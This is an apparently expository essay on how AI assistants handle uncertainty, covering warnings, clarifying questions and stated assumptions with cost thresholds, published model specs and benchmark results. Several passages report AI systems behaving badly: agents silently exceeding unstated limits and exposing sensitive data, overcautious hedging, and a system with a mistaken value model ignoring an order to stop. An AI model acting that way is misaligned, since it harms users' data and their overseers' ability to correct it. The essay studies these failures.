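| Will the copy finish before Monday morning? | No, the time varies | No | Yes, they could tell staff to expect a delay | Warn |
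| Will it finish at two or at three on Sunday morning? | No | No | No | Say nothing |
| Could the job corrupt a table? | Partly, with a trial on a copy | No | Yes, they could keep the old system for a week | Test, then warn of what remains |

The assistant should look for the answer before asking the user, because its time is usually less valuable than theirs. OpenAI (2025) takes the same approach in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A model should first check the context, files and the web, and ask the user only if it is still unsure. Looking first also protects users from the error that Liu and colleagues found, in which models treated a request as ambiguous when they actually lacked knowledge.

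Searching before asking can be the wrong order when the search is slow. An assistant shouldn't take an hour to read old emails to work out whether closed accounts matter if the user is online and could answer at once. Often it can ask and keep working while it waits. OpenAI wants models to begin preliminary work while a question is open, where feasible. The assistant could copy the active customers while it waits to hear about the closed accounts, because every reading of the request includes the active ones.

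### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose the assistant has converted the customers' phone numbers to a new format and puts the chance of a mistake at p. A mistake that nobody catches costs the user L, and a check that would catch it costs c. A user who relies on the conversion without checking loses pL on average. A user who checks pays c whether or not there is a mistake. Checking is therefore cheaper when

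pL > c, or p > c/L.

A warning that prompts the check is worth giving above this threshold and not below it.

Suppose checking the numbers takes a few minutes of the user's time, worth $10. If delivery drivers use the numbers and a mistake would cost $400 in missed deliveries, the threshold for warning the user is 10/400, or 2.5%. If the numbers are for an occasional text-message newsletter and a mistake would cost $50, the threshold is 20%. An assistant that sees a 10% chance of a mistake should warn the user about the drivers' numbers, because the expected loss without a check is $40. The expected loss for the newsletter is $5, less than the $10 check, so the assistant should say nothing.

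The check can be any precaution, such as making a backup or postponing the job, so c is the burden of the least burdensome one that works. If that precaution catches only half of all mistakes, the threshold doubles.

The same threshold determines when reassurance is useful. Someone who checks everything gains nothing from a warning but benefits from learning that they can skip the newsletter numbers, because checking them costs $10 and avoids an average loss of $5.

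The calculation so far ignores the cost of reading the warning. If that cost is a, and the user then makes the check with probability r, the warning is worth r(pL − c) − a on average, so it is worth giving when p > (c + a/r)/L. With a = $1 and the drivers' numbers, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 2.75% for a user who acts on every warning, and to 3.75% for one who acts on one in five. By this formula, people who mostly ignore warnings should get fewer of them, which is uncomfortable because they may also be the most exposed to mistakes. For these users, a designer would do better to automate the check.

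### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the request to move the customer records could mean active customers only or all customers, and the assistant assigns probability q to the less likely reading. If it guesses, it will choose the likelier reading and be wrong with probability q. Let R be the loss from redoing the work, and k the loss to the user, in time and interruption, from being asked a question. Asking is better than guessing when qR > k, or q > k/R. This is the rule from *Value of Information*, reduced to two readings. Similar reasoning underlies the off-switch game, in which a machine that is unsure what a person wants does better by letting that person stop it.

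If rework costs $60 (R) and asking costs $5 (k), the assistant should ask when the less likely reading has more than a 5/60, or about 8%, chance of being correct. At 30%, asking saves $18 of rework on average, so the assistant should ask. At 5%, it saves only $3, so the assistant should state its assumption ("I'm moving active customers only") and start.

With two readings, the chance q that the best guess is wrong can't exceed 50%, so a question is never worthwhile if redoing the work is less than twice as much trouble as asking. With three or more readings, the best guess can be wrong more than half the time. This may explain two of OpenAI's examples that otherwise look inconsistent. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume New York and mention that there are other Rochesters, without asking whether the user meant Minnesota. When a user asks who is on the Giants'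 roster, the model may ask which team the user means, because two American teams and a Japanese one have that name. If the model has a record that the user follows the San Francisco team, it can answer directly.

Stating an assumption only works if someone reads it in time. Suppose reading it costs the user 50 cents, a user who is present corrects a wrong assumption before the work starts 80% of the time, and each correction costs $5. The average total costs are then as follows.

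| Chance of the less likely reading | Guess silently | State the assumption, user present | State the assumption, user away | Ask before starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18.00 | $5.30 | $18.50 | $5.00 |
| 5% | $3.00 | $1.30 | $3.50 | $5.00 |

When the user is present, stating the assumption takes almost the same time on average as asking, counting any rework, even if the guess has a 30% chance of being wrong. At 5%, it takes much less. Once the user has left for the weekend, stating the assumption prevents no rework, so an assistant that will work alone should ask more questions before it starts than one in a conversation. It should still write down its assumptions, because the table's figures depend on the user noticing a wrong guess on Monday, and a note makes that more likely.

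### Where the thresholds can mislead

The rules need known costs, calibrated estimates and a user who responds sensibly. An assistant often has none of these.

The user knows whether drivers or a newsletter will use the phone numbers, but the assistant may see only a column called "phone_2". If it considers the two uses equally likely, it should use the average loss of $225, which gives a threshold of 4.4%. It should therefore warn the user when there is a 10% chance that a number is wrong. On average, the resulting check wastes $5 if the numbers are for the newsletter and saves $30 if they are for the drivers.

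Calibration matters most near the threshold. An assistant that puts the chance of a mistake at 1% when it is really 5% will say nothing about the drivers' numbers, and its user will lose $10 more on average than if they had checked. Developers will struggle to detect this overconfidence because such errors are rare. An error rate of 2.5% on all 200 *ConfidenceBench* questions would produce just five mistakes. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a calibrated assistant could still give every answer the same confidence. When the stakes are equal, it would then warn about every answer or none.

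As for the sensible user, people may ignore a warning or reject good work because of it, and experiments have found both.

Doubts that are too small to raise individually can also be worth raising together. Suppose the migration has forty field mappings, each with a 2% chance of a $400 mistake. Each is below the 2.5% threshold, so an assistant that considers them one at a time says nothing. Yet the expected total loss is $320, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 55%. If the only check is to inspect each field for $10, the assistant should still say nothing, because forty inspections cost $400. But if the user could authorise a single $100 trial run that would expose every bad mapping, the assistant should tell them. It should group its doubts by the check that would settle them before comparing them with a threshold.

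Averages are a poor guide when the user could not recover from a loss. If a wrong command would wipe the only copy of the records, at a cost of $1 million, a $10 check is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds one in 100,000. No assistant can reliably estimate so small a chance, so a fixed rule to confirm such commands is safer than a calculation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but supports rules where errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical.

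A request for confirmation also has to include enough information for the user to decide whether to approve the action. For sensitive or irreversible actions, OpenAI wants the model to state what information it will send, who will receive it, and whether the recipient looks trustworthy or the request seems unusual.

### The standards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The rule of thumb in OpenAI's October 2025 Spec is to communicate uncertainty whenever it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". Doing so matters more when the model is less sure or a wrong answer could do more harm (p and L in the warning rule). The effort of checking matters only indirectly, because a user won't act on a warning if acting takes too much effort. The words "or should" extend the rule to warnings that a user would wrongly ignore. If the next command will wipe a table, the assistant should say so even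 to a user who clicks past every message.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't show how likely an answer must be before the model should give it, but invented values for the five outcomes can. Let them be 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3, and let s be the chance that the answer is right. Then

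- a confident answer is worth s − 3(1 − s);
- a hedged answer is worth 0.8s − (1 − s);
- no answer is worth 0.

With these values, the model should decline when s is below 56%, hedge when it is between 56% and 91%, and answer plainly when it is above 91%. If a confident error is much worse, such as −11 for a wrong drug dose, hedging remains best up to 98%.

In this scheme, hedging a right answer reduces its value by a fifth. OpenAI's examples apply the same idea. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello", a string of characters that a standard formula produces from a text. Because that hash appears all over the web, OpenAI counts it as a minor fault if the model gives the right answer but adds "If I remember correctly". For the hash of "gremlin", which the model hasn't memorised, it should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. OpenAI also considers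 it a violation to decline a hard competition problem in mathematics as too hard, but only a minor fault to try, fail and admit it.

The Spec lists five causes of uncertainty: limited knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear intent or instructions, questions to which the world offers no definite answer, and predictions. Four mainly concern facts, while the third covers both specification and intent. The list includes competence only as limited reasoning, but one of the Spec's examples deals with it directly. When a user wants a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables, a model that is very unsure of its count should deliver the poem and suggest that the user double-check it. The suggested wordings also help users decide what to check, because "If my calculations are correct" and "If my information is up to date" point to different problems.

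By default, OpenAI wants the model to express uncertainty in everyday phrases and avoid percentages unless the user or developer requests them. This works when the assistant knows the stakes, since it can compare p with c/L and tell the user only that a check is worthwhile. It works less well when only the user knows the stakes. "There may be mistakes in the phone numbers" doesn't help users decide whether to check, since their threshold could be 2.5% or 20%. A rough probability seems the better default for a delegated task whose value the assistant can't judge.

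The Spec's passages on warnings and clarifying questions are both guidelines, its weakest level of instruction, which context alone can override. A developer's demand for a strict format could therefore lead the model to omit a useful warning. OpenAI gives an example that avoids this, in which a developer wants a program translated into JavaScript and will accept only valid code. The model should state its assumption about where the program will run, rather than ask, and put it in a comment at the top of the code, which a person can read and the computer ignores.

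OpenAI has since revised the Spec. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the section's title suggests more attention to competence. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a reorganisation of the whole document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

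In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, but he would have kept one distinction from the old one. The 2025 version separated misaligned goals, which include misunderstanding the task, from errors in carrying it out. It recommended clarifying questions to prevent misunderstandings, and listed expressing uncertainty among the remedies for execution errors. The new version groups both as failures that originate with the model. The different remedies are a good reason to keep them apart, since an assistant that has misunderstood the task may be justifiably confident in its execution while doing the wrong job.

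Published standards are also only targets. OpenAI measured its models' compliance with the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole Spec, so a model could do better or worse on uncertainty alone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques. The company also expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on skills that explicit rules can't fully capture, such as communicating uncertainty well.

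Anthropic relies on such skills more heavily. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be calibrated and forthright, which means volunteering information the user would want. They give no formula for either. They also reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

Forthrightness and OpenAI's rule of thumb can give different results when a user would want to know about a doubt that would not change what they do. For example, if the assistant had to guess what an old, unused field meant, the user might want to know that it guessed, even though no decision depends on the field's meaning.

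### Full or selective disclosure

People who want assistants to disclose more can appeal to honesty. An assistant that estimates a 2% chance of error but presents its work without comment lets the user believe that it is certain. Users who have learned that an assistant warns them about serious doubts will also take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, and warnings based on the typical confidence scores that Yona and colleagues reviewed would miss many errors.

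They can also appeal to autonomy. Any threshold for mentioning a doubt depends on a judgement about what the user's time and losses are worth, and an assistant that filters its doubts makes that judgement for the user, usually without telling them. In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The same objection seems to apply to a model that privately decides what someone needs to worry about.

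The usual reply is that constant hedging makes users miss the warnings that matter, as may happen with drug allergy alerts in hospitals. The warning rule shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an assistant delivers 100 pieces of work, where a mistake in any piece would cost the user $400 and checking a piece costs $10. Five have a 20% chance of a mistake and the other 95 have a 0.5% chance. If the assistant warns only about the risky five and the user checks just those, the user gains $350 on average compared with checking nothing. If it instead adds the same caveat to all 100, the user may tire of caveats and check twenty pieces at random. On average, those include one risky piece, for a gain of $70, and nineteen safe ones, for a loss of $8 each, which leaves the user $82 worse off than with no warnings.

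This argument is strong against uniform caveats but weaker against full disclosure. If the assistant marked each piece with its own risk, the user could find the five risky ones and would still know about the rest. But reading 100 labels takes time and attention, which may be a considerable burden for someone who delegated the work to avoid thinking about it.

Users seem to dislike caveats. When OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model in March 2026, it announced fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" and attributed the change to user feedback. Although such feedback is good evidence that caveats annoy people, it doesn't reliably show which ones they could do without, because a user who never learns of an error has no reason to complain about a missing warning.

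Askell and colleagues at Anthropic also worry that habitual caution could affect the model itself. Their example is a rule always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even where this doesn't serve the person. They think training on this rule could teach a model that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. If they are right, training a model to attach a caveat to every answer might do the same, and the caveats would then protect the developer more than the user.

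Much of the dispute goes away if the assistant decides separately whether to interrupt the user and whether to record a doubt. The thresholds are for interruptions, which use up attention. A list of smaller doubts that the user can open at any time takes almost none, and if the assistant also answers truthfully when asked how sure it is, it can hardly be accused of hiding anything. The list doesn't help when a doubt looks minor to the assistant but would look serious to the user, who may not open it until the damage is done. To catch those doubts, the assistant should find out the stakes from the user before starting work. If the user mentions on Friday that drivers will be using the phone numbers on Monday, the assistant knows to warn at 2.5% rather than 20%.

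## When the instructions are incomplete

An assistant can mishandle an incomplete instruction by asking the user for something it could have found itself, or by filling the gap with a guess and not mentioning it. In the database migration, "What is the address of the old database?" is a needless question if the address is in a configuration file that the assistant has already opened. It takes a minute of the user's time, and if they have left for the weekend, it stalls the job until Monday. The assistant would be making a silent assumption if it left out the closed accounts and reported, "I've moved all the customer records." This mistake is harder to notice than a needless question because the job appears to have succeeded. The user may discover it weeks later, when a former customer asks for a refund and the new database has no record of them.

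### Four gaps in an instruction

Sometimes the words of an instruction fit more than one thing. "The new database", for example, could mean the live one or a test copy. The assistant should first check names, dates and recent activity, which often show which one the user means. If two candidates remain and writing to the wrong one would overwrite something, it should ask. If the wrong choice would be easy to undo, it can pick the likelier one and tell the user which it chose.

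A missing parameter is a value that the task needs but the instruction leaves out, such as the hour at which copying should start. Many parameters have a precedent. If the last migration began at 10 p.m. on a Friday, the assistant can schedule this one for the same time and tell the user. The closed accounts have no precedent, so the assistant should ask the user about them.

Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the user wants every phone number kept exactly as it is, and also wants the new database to reject numbers without a country code. The assistant should first check whether any numbers lack a code. If some do, it can look for a plan that satisfies both demands, such as storing the original text in a second column. If it finds none, it should ask which demand to relax rather than choose one and state the assumption, because either choice would break an explicit instruction.

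Finally, the user may not say how to judge whether the work succeeded. The assistant can usually write a test and state it before starting. For example, it might require that both databases have the same number of records, that a random sample of 200 records match exactly, and that the monthly sales report show the same total. A strict test is fairly safe to assume, because work that passes it will also pass most looser ones. The assistant should ask the user when a strict test would add a day to the job, or when only the user knows what else depends on the data.

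### Whether an answer would help

Some ambiguous requests don't need a clarifying question. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, give the example "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but rarely does. They therefore wanted systems to predict how much clarification would improve the answer, not just whether the input is ambiguous. A question helps only if the user could plausibly mean more than one thing and the model can do the task once it knows which. An assistant should weigh this predicted improvement against the inconvenience of asking.

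Zhang and Choi tested several methods for choosing which inputs to ask the user about. Each method could ask about only 10% of inputs, and its score was the share it captured of the total gain from clarifying everything. Choosing at random captures 10%. Their own method has the model write a clarifying question, simulate ten replies from users, group the replies that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users meant awards won and 20% meant nominations.

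Across six combinations of models and language tasks, this method captured between 6% and 24% of the gain. Its AUROC for identifying inputs that clarification would improve was between 0.50 and 0.63. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, so these figures are a poor guide to current assistants, but the definition of the problem still applies.

However, the method doesn't quite measure what the definition describes. The entropy can be high even when every interpretation leads to the same answer, as with two backups that are equally likely to finish on time.

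### Routing a doubt to the user or the tools

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, deal with this problem by comparing the actions that each reading of the instructions would lead to. They first counted how often an assistant needs the user's input, using recorded sessions from τ-bench, a simulation in which an AI agent handles retail orders and airline bookings for a customer played by another model. GPT-5.5 labelled the sessions and the researchers corrected the labels, which gave 19,022 steps at which something was uncertain. At 89.1% of these steps, the agent could resolve the uncertainty from its tools, the company's policy, the conversation so far or a calculation. These include 645 steps at which the agent asked the customer for something it could have looked up. At the other 10.9%, the agent needed the customer's input, for example to choose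 a return flight.

The 89.1% is not the share of missing details that an assistant can fill in by itself, because it also includes 1,751 checks of calculations and 1,243 checks that a plan was complete, which have little to do with what the customer left out. The largest category is also the closest to an incomplete instruction. It contains 6,438 steps at which the agent had to work out which customer, order or booking was meant. These make up about three in four of the steps when combined with the 2,075 that needed the customer.

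The routing method chooses at each step between asking the user, checking the tools and acting:

1. A model makes five independent guesses at what the user wants.
2. For each guess it proposes four next actions, then estimates how probable every proposed action is under every guess.
3. If the guesses lead to different actions, the assistant asks the user.
4. If the guesses agree but the next action is still uncertain, the assistant checks its tools or the policy.
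5. Otherwise it acts.

Let p_k be the probabilities of the actions under guess k, and p̄ their average over the guesses. The score for asking is the average KL(p_k‖p̄), and the score for checking is the average H(p_k). The two scores add up to the entropy of p̄, which is the same split as in the backup example, with actions in place of outcomes. If the score for asking exceeds 0.25, the assistant asks. Otherwise, if the score for checking exceeds 0.20, it checks. Asking comes first because what to look up may depend on what the user wants.

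Suppose three of the five guesses make it certain that the assistant should copy only active accounts, and the other two make it certain that it should copy all of them. Averaging the guesses gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the asking score is 0.67 (using natural logarithms), the checking score is 0, and the assistant asks. If all five guesses agree on what to copy but leave two field types equally likely, the asking score is 0, the checking score is 0.69, and the assistant opens the manual.

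The thresholds stay the same however serious a mistake would be. If one guess in five differs from the rest, the score can be 0.50, which is high enough for the assistant to ask a clarifying question regardless of whether a mistake would take a minute or a week to fix. A designer would do better to raise the threshold when mistakes are easy to fix.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model to write the questions, rewarding it when the reply made the customer's true goal or the correct next action more probable. They tested the whole system on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

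| Method | Retail tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Only asks the user | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Only checks the tools | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Model picks the route directly | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| Full routing method | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Routing has the best average and takes the fewest steps, but its lead is modest. The average weights the 50 airline tasks as heavily as the 115 retail ones, so solving one more airline task would raise it by a whole point. The stronger evidence is that routing also helped a better agent, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 37.1% to 48.2%.

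The method transfers reasonably well between kinds of customer service. The researchers trained it and set its thresholds on retail tasks only, so the airline results test it in an unfamiliar domain. On a newer version of the benchmark that adds telecoms, it solved 29.0% of tasks, compared with 27.2% for the best earlier method. However, the thresholds need to be reset for each model.

The 89.1% figure is less likely to hold for other tasks. Retail and airline agents have complete records and a written policy, and the simulated customers want things those records cover. An assistant migrating a database has the records but may have no policy on closed accounts, and one building new software has much less to look up.

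### Vague words and look-alikes

A router can only ask about an ambiguity that the model detects. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells an AI which pieces to place. Only the AI sees the 24 pieces available. The researchers took recorded sessions and replaced the person's instructions with more or less precise ones, which gave a scale of five levels:

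- the piece's number, colour, pattern and position;
- its colour, pattern and position;
- the person's original words;
- its colour only ("Place the pink piece.");
- no description at all ("Place the next piece.").

When the models saw pictures of the board, each step towards vaguer instructions lowered accuracy by about 21 points for GPT-4.1, about 20 for GPT-5 and about 16 for GPT-5.5. The share of turns on which the models placed a piece, rather than withholding a move, fell by 23 to 24 points per step for the two newer models and by 9 for GPT-4.1.

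Withholding a move avoids a mistake, but the task advances only if the model also asks for the information it needs. With the original instructions, GPT-5 placed nothing on about 23% of turns and asked a clarifying question on 17%. GPT-5.5 asked on 6% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%. An assistant that stops on Friday night without asking a question does less damage than one that guesses wrong, but both waste the weekend.

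A second experiment kept the instruction the same and added similar pieces to the board. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, much as it did with vaguer wording, but the models placed pieces almost as readily as before and reported only slightly more uncertainty. They often moved most of their probability to one of the look-alikes instead of spreading it over them.

This is a serious weakness for delegated work, where even a precisely worded instruction can match several things. An assistant told to "copy the customers table" may find "customers", "customers_old" and "customers_final" in the old database. Before acting on a name, an assistant should list everything it could refer to, however confident the assistant is, because the search takes a second. Newer models than these three may be better at spotting similar names, but the search is still worth doing.

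### Coding agents with underspecified tasks

Coding agents write and run software for a user, often for hours at a time. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, some files, and an instruction to ask about anything unclear. A simulated client who knew the full requirements answered its questions. The table shows how many tasks two of the agents completed under different conditions.

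| Agent | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions while coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Asking before coding recovered 62% of the success that GPT-5.6 Luna had lost to missing information, and 52% of what GLM-5.3 Flash had lost. The first column also shows why the τ-bench figures don't apply here. Without the client, these agents completed only about one task in twenty, even though they could inspect the supplied files as much as they liked. A task counts as complete only if the software meets every requirement, but the agents also met just 36% to 38% of the individual requirements.

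The answers didn't recover everything, mainly because the agents stopped asking too soon. Across nine models, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when the questions ended. The agents understood most of the requirements that were fully disclosed, getting them wrong only 3% to 6% of the time when questioned about them.

Asking while coding worked much worse than asking first. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that agents confuse their earlier assumptions with the client's later corrections. If so, asking first suits delegation, because users are most likely to be available at the start. But in simulated conversations about 341 games, websites and small apps, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (*Don't Guess, Just Ask*, 2026) found that new requirements often emerged late, when users changed their minds. The models that asked the most effective questions didn't necessarily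 write the best requirement documents, so an assistant also needs to keep an up-to-date record of what the user has said.

Agents ask much less when nobody tells them to. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed one type of information at a time or made it vague. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The agents asked for clarification in 9% to 11% of the incomplete tasks in three harnesses and 27% in the fourth, and the harness made more difference than the model.

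| Information missing from the task | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% | 77% |
| The result to deliver | 14% | 93% | 13% |
| Which inputs or sources to use | 21% | 92% | 19% |
| What the agent may not do | 78% | 5% | 0% |

The last row shows the worst outcome of silent assumptions. The agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule that the user had in mind and hadn't stated. With one pairing of model and harness, 95% of these runs exposed sensitive data. The score of zero is harsh, because nobody can reliably follow an unstated rule and the researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach. Still, the result shows that a missing restriction, unlike a missing input, doesn't stop the work, so the agent has little reason to ask.

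Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised success by 24 points when the instructions left out the desired result, but by only 3 when they left out the restrictions. The researchers didn't answer the questions, but assumed that an agent that asked would do as well as it did with complete instructions. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that designers shouldn't rely on an agent's own doubts to protect private data. Before any delegated task, the assistant should establish what it may read, change and delete, even when it has no doubts.

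Agents also ask many questions that don't address the missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Of the 609 questions they asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about neither. In the migration, "Do you want this done over the weekend?" would belong to the 53%. Some of these questions were justified because certain users had asked to review the work before the agent went ahead. When agents did ask about an omitted requirement, they eventually met it in 24 of 53 cases.

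The share of vague instructions that prompt a question is a poor measure by itself, since an assistant that always asks would score 100%. *CLEAT* (2026) also counts clear instructions, where the right decision is not to ask. Its method asked a question in response to 86% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask for 84% of all instructions.

### Stating an assumption instead

When a question isn't worth the interruption, the assistant can state its assumption and carry on. The closest evidence that this helps comes from the puzzle. In the recorded sessions, the AI often just repeated the person's vague description when it reported a move. So Poelitz and colleagues varied the AI's message and had 210 people judge recorded moves without seeing the pieces. The d′ values below are calculated from the acceptance rates, as in the earlier experiments on advice.

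| AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 0.0 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.6 |
| Description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 1.0 |
| Description, plus a hedge when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | 0.3 |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Naming the piece let them catch many more errors without rejecting more right moves. Well-placed hedges helped further, but the researchers placed them by looking up which moves were wrong, which a real assistant can't do. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did no better than naming the piece alone and may have done worse, though that difference could be due to chance. A precise description doesn't require the assistant to know when it is wrong, because the user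 makes the comparison.

The participants judged one move at a time and had nothing else to do. A user who comes back on Monday to a finished migration will probably read less carefully, so the assistant has to make its choice obvious. "I moved the customer records" only repeats the instruction. If the assistant instead writes "I moved the 41,000 active accounts and left the 3,200 closed ones in the old database," the user can see what it decided and what the alternative was.

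If the assistant copies the active accounts first and keeps the old database running, a wrong assumption about the closed accounts is also easy to correct. These precautions don't work for an assumption about what the assistant is allowed to read or delete. If it opens the payroll table on Saturday because nobody told it not to, disclosing that in a note on Monday won't undo it.

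## When the user's goals or preferences are unclear

An instruction can be complete and still fail to achieve what the user wants. Suppose the user tells the assistant to copy all 41,000 active accounts to the new database by eight on Monday morning and to leave every field unchanged. The user wants the records so that the sales team can win back customers who left last year, and wrongly believes that the system keeps former customers marked as active for two years. Even if the assistant follows the instruction perfectly, the sales team will have no former customers to call.

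*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) formally defines a stated goal as misaligned with the user's true goal if some sequence of actions open to the assistant would achieve the stated goal but not the true one. In the paper's example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the user's checking account and triggers overdraft fees. The definition is very broad, because an assistant could meet almost any stated goal in some way that the user would hate. The assistant needs to know whether its own plan is one of those ways.

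An assistant can find out what the user wants by asking how they expect the work to go. A user who replies "then sales can start ringing the people we lost" has revealed the mistake about active accounts. However, models may not draw the right conclusion from such a reply. Sikes and Sreedharan gave language models the user's expected plan in about 500 planning puzzles and asked them to identify all the user's goals, including some the instruction had left out. With the better of two prompts, the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle. It named all the hidden goals, without adding wrong ones, in only 15% to 56% of puzzles. Results improved a lot in some types of puzzle when the researchers told the models to question a simulated user first. No model asked a question without being told to, though the task didn't invite one.

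### Why doubt about preferences is a reason to consult

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a general argument for consulting the user. In the game, a robot can take an action, do nothing, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action is worth U to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, who knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

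A person who decides well approves the action when U is positive and refuses it when U is negative. Consulting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0). Without consulting, the robot must choose between the average of U and 0. The gain from consulting is the smaller of two amounts:

- P(U > 0) × the average of U when it is positive, which the robot would miss by doing nothing;
- P(U < 0) × the average of −U when it is negative, which is the harm it would risk by acting.

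Neither amount can be negative, so consulting never does worse. It does strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to switch off the old database as soon as the copy is finished. Switching it off is worth +10 if the user mainly wants to stop paying for it, and −20 if the user wants staff to be able to fall back on it. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user mainly wants to stop paying for it.

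- Switching it off is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Leaving it on is worth 0.
- Consulting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, before the cost of asking.

The assistant should therefore ask the user if asking reduces the payoff by less than 6. If it can't ask, it should leave the database on, and would miss the gain of 10 whenever the user wanted to save money.

### When the user errs

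The argument assumes that the user knows what they want and says so accurately. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, the value of consulting in the example falls to 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. The table shows the same calculation for a more confident assistant.

| Chance that the user wants it off | Act | Consult, user never errs | Consult, user errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which consulting is worse |
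|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |

An assistant that is unsure what the user wants should consult the user, even if the user's answers are fairly unreliable. If the assistant is already very confident, the answer helps so little that a few mistakes by the user are enough to cancel the benefit.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes this objection with the example of an assistant that may book a hotel. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user's answer is reliable. The assistant should therefore book without asking if the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. That isn't a high rate, because people misspeak, change their minds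 and deceive themselves.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If the assistant is free to act against the user's answer, asking can't make it worse off on average, given the usual assumptions about rational choice. But an assistant that thinks 2% of answers are misleading would book the hotel even if the user said no, which is hardly better for the user than not being consulted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, they point out, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also show how the two considerations trade off when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

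gain from consulting = σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to approve as the action gets better for them. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term rises with the robot's doubt and the person's reliability, and the second term is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

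### When the assistant is wrongly certain

Suppose the true chance that the user wants the old database off is 60%, but the assistant believes it is 99%. The assistant calculates an expected payoff of 9.7 from switching the database off immediately and 9.9 from asking first, before counting the burden of asking. If that burden reduces the payoff by 0.5, the assistant switches the database off without asking, and the true expected payoff is −2. Asking first would have had an expected payoff of 5.5, even after subtracting the 0.5.

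An assistant's uncertainty can't protect the user if the assistant is confident where it should be unsure. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system with a 10% chance of a sign error in its description of what people value. With this error, the system treats a loss of 50 as a gain, so it ignores an order to stop. This happens in 5% of cases and loses 2.5 on average, more than the system can ever gain when it works. Programming the system to stop whenever someone tells it to makes the average outcome positive again, but only if the system can't avoid situations in which people can give that order.

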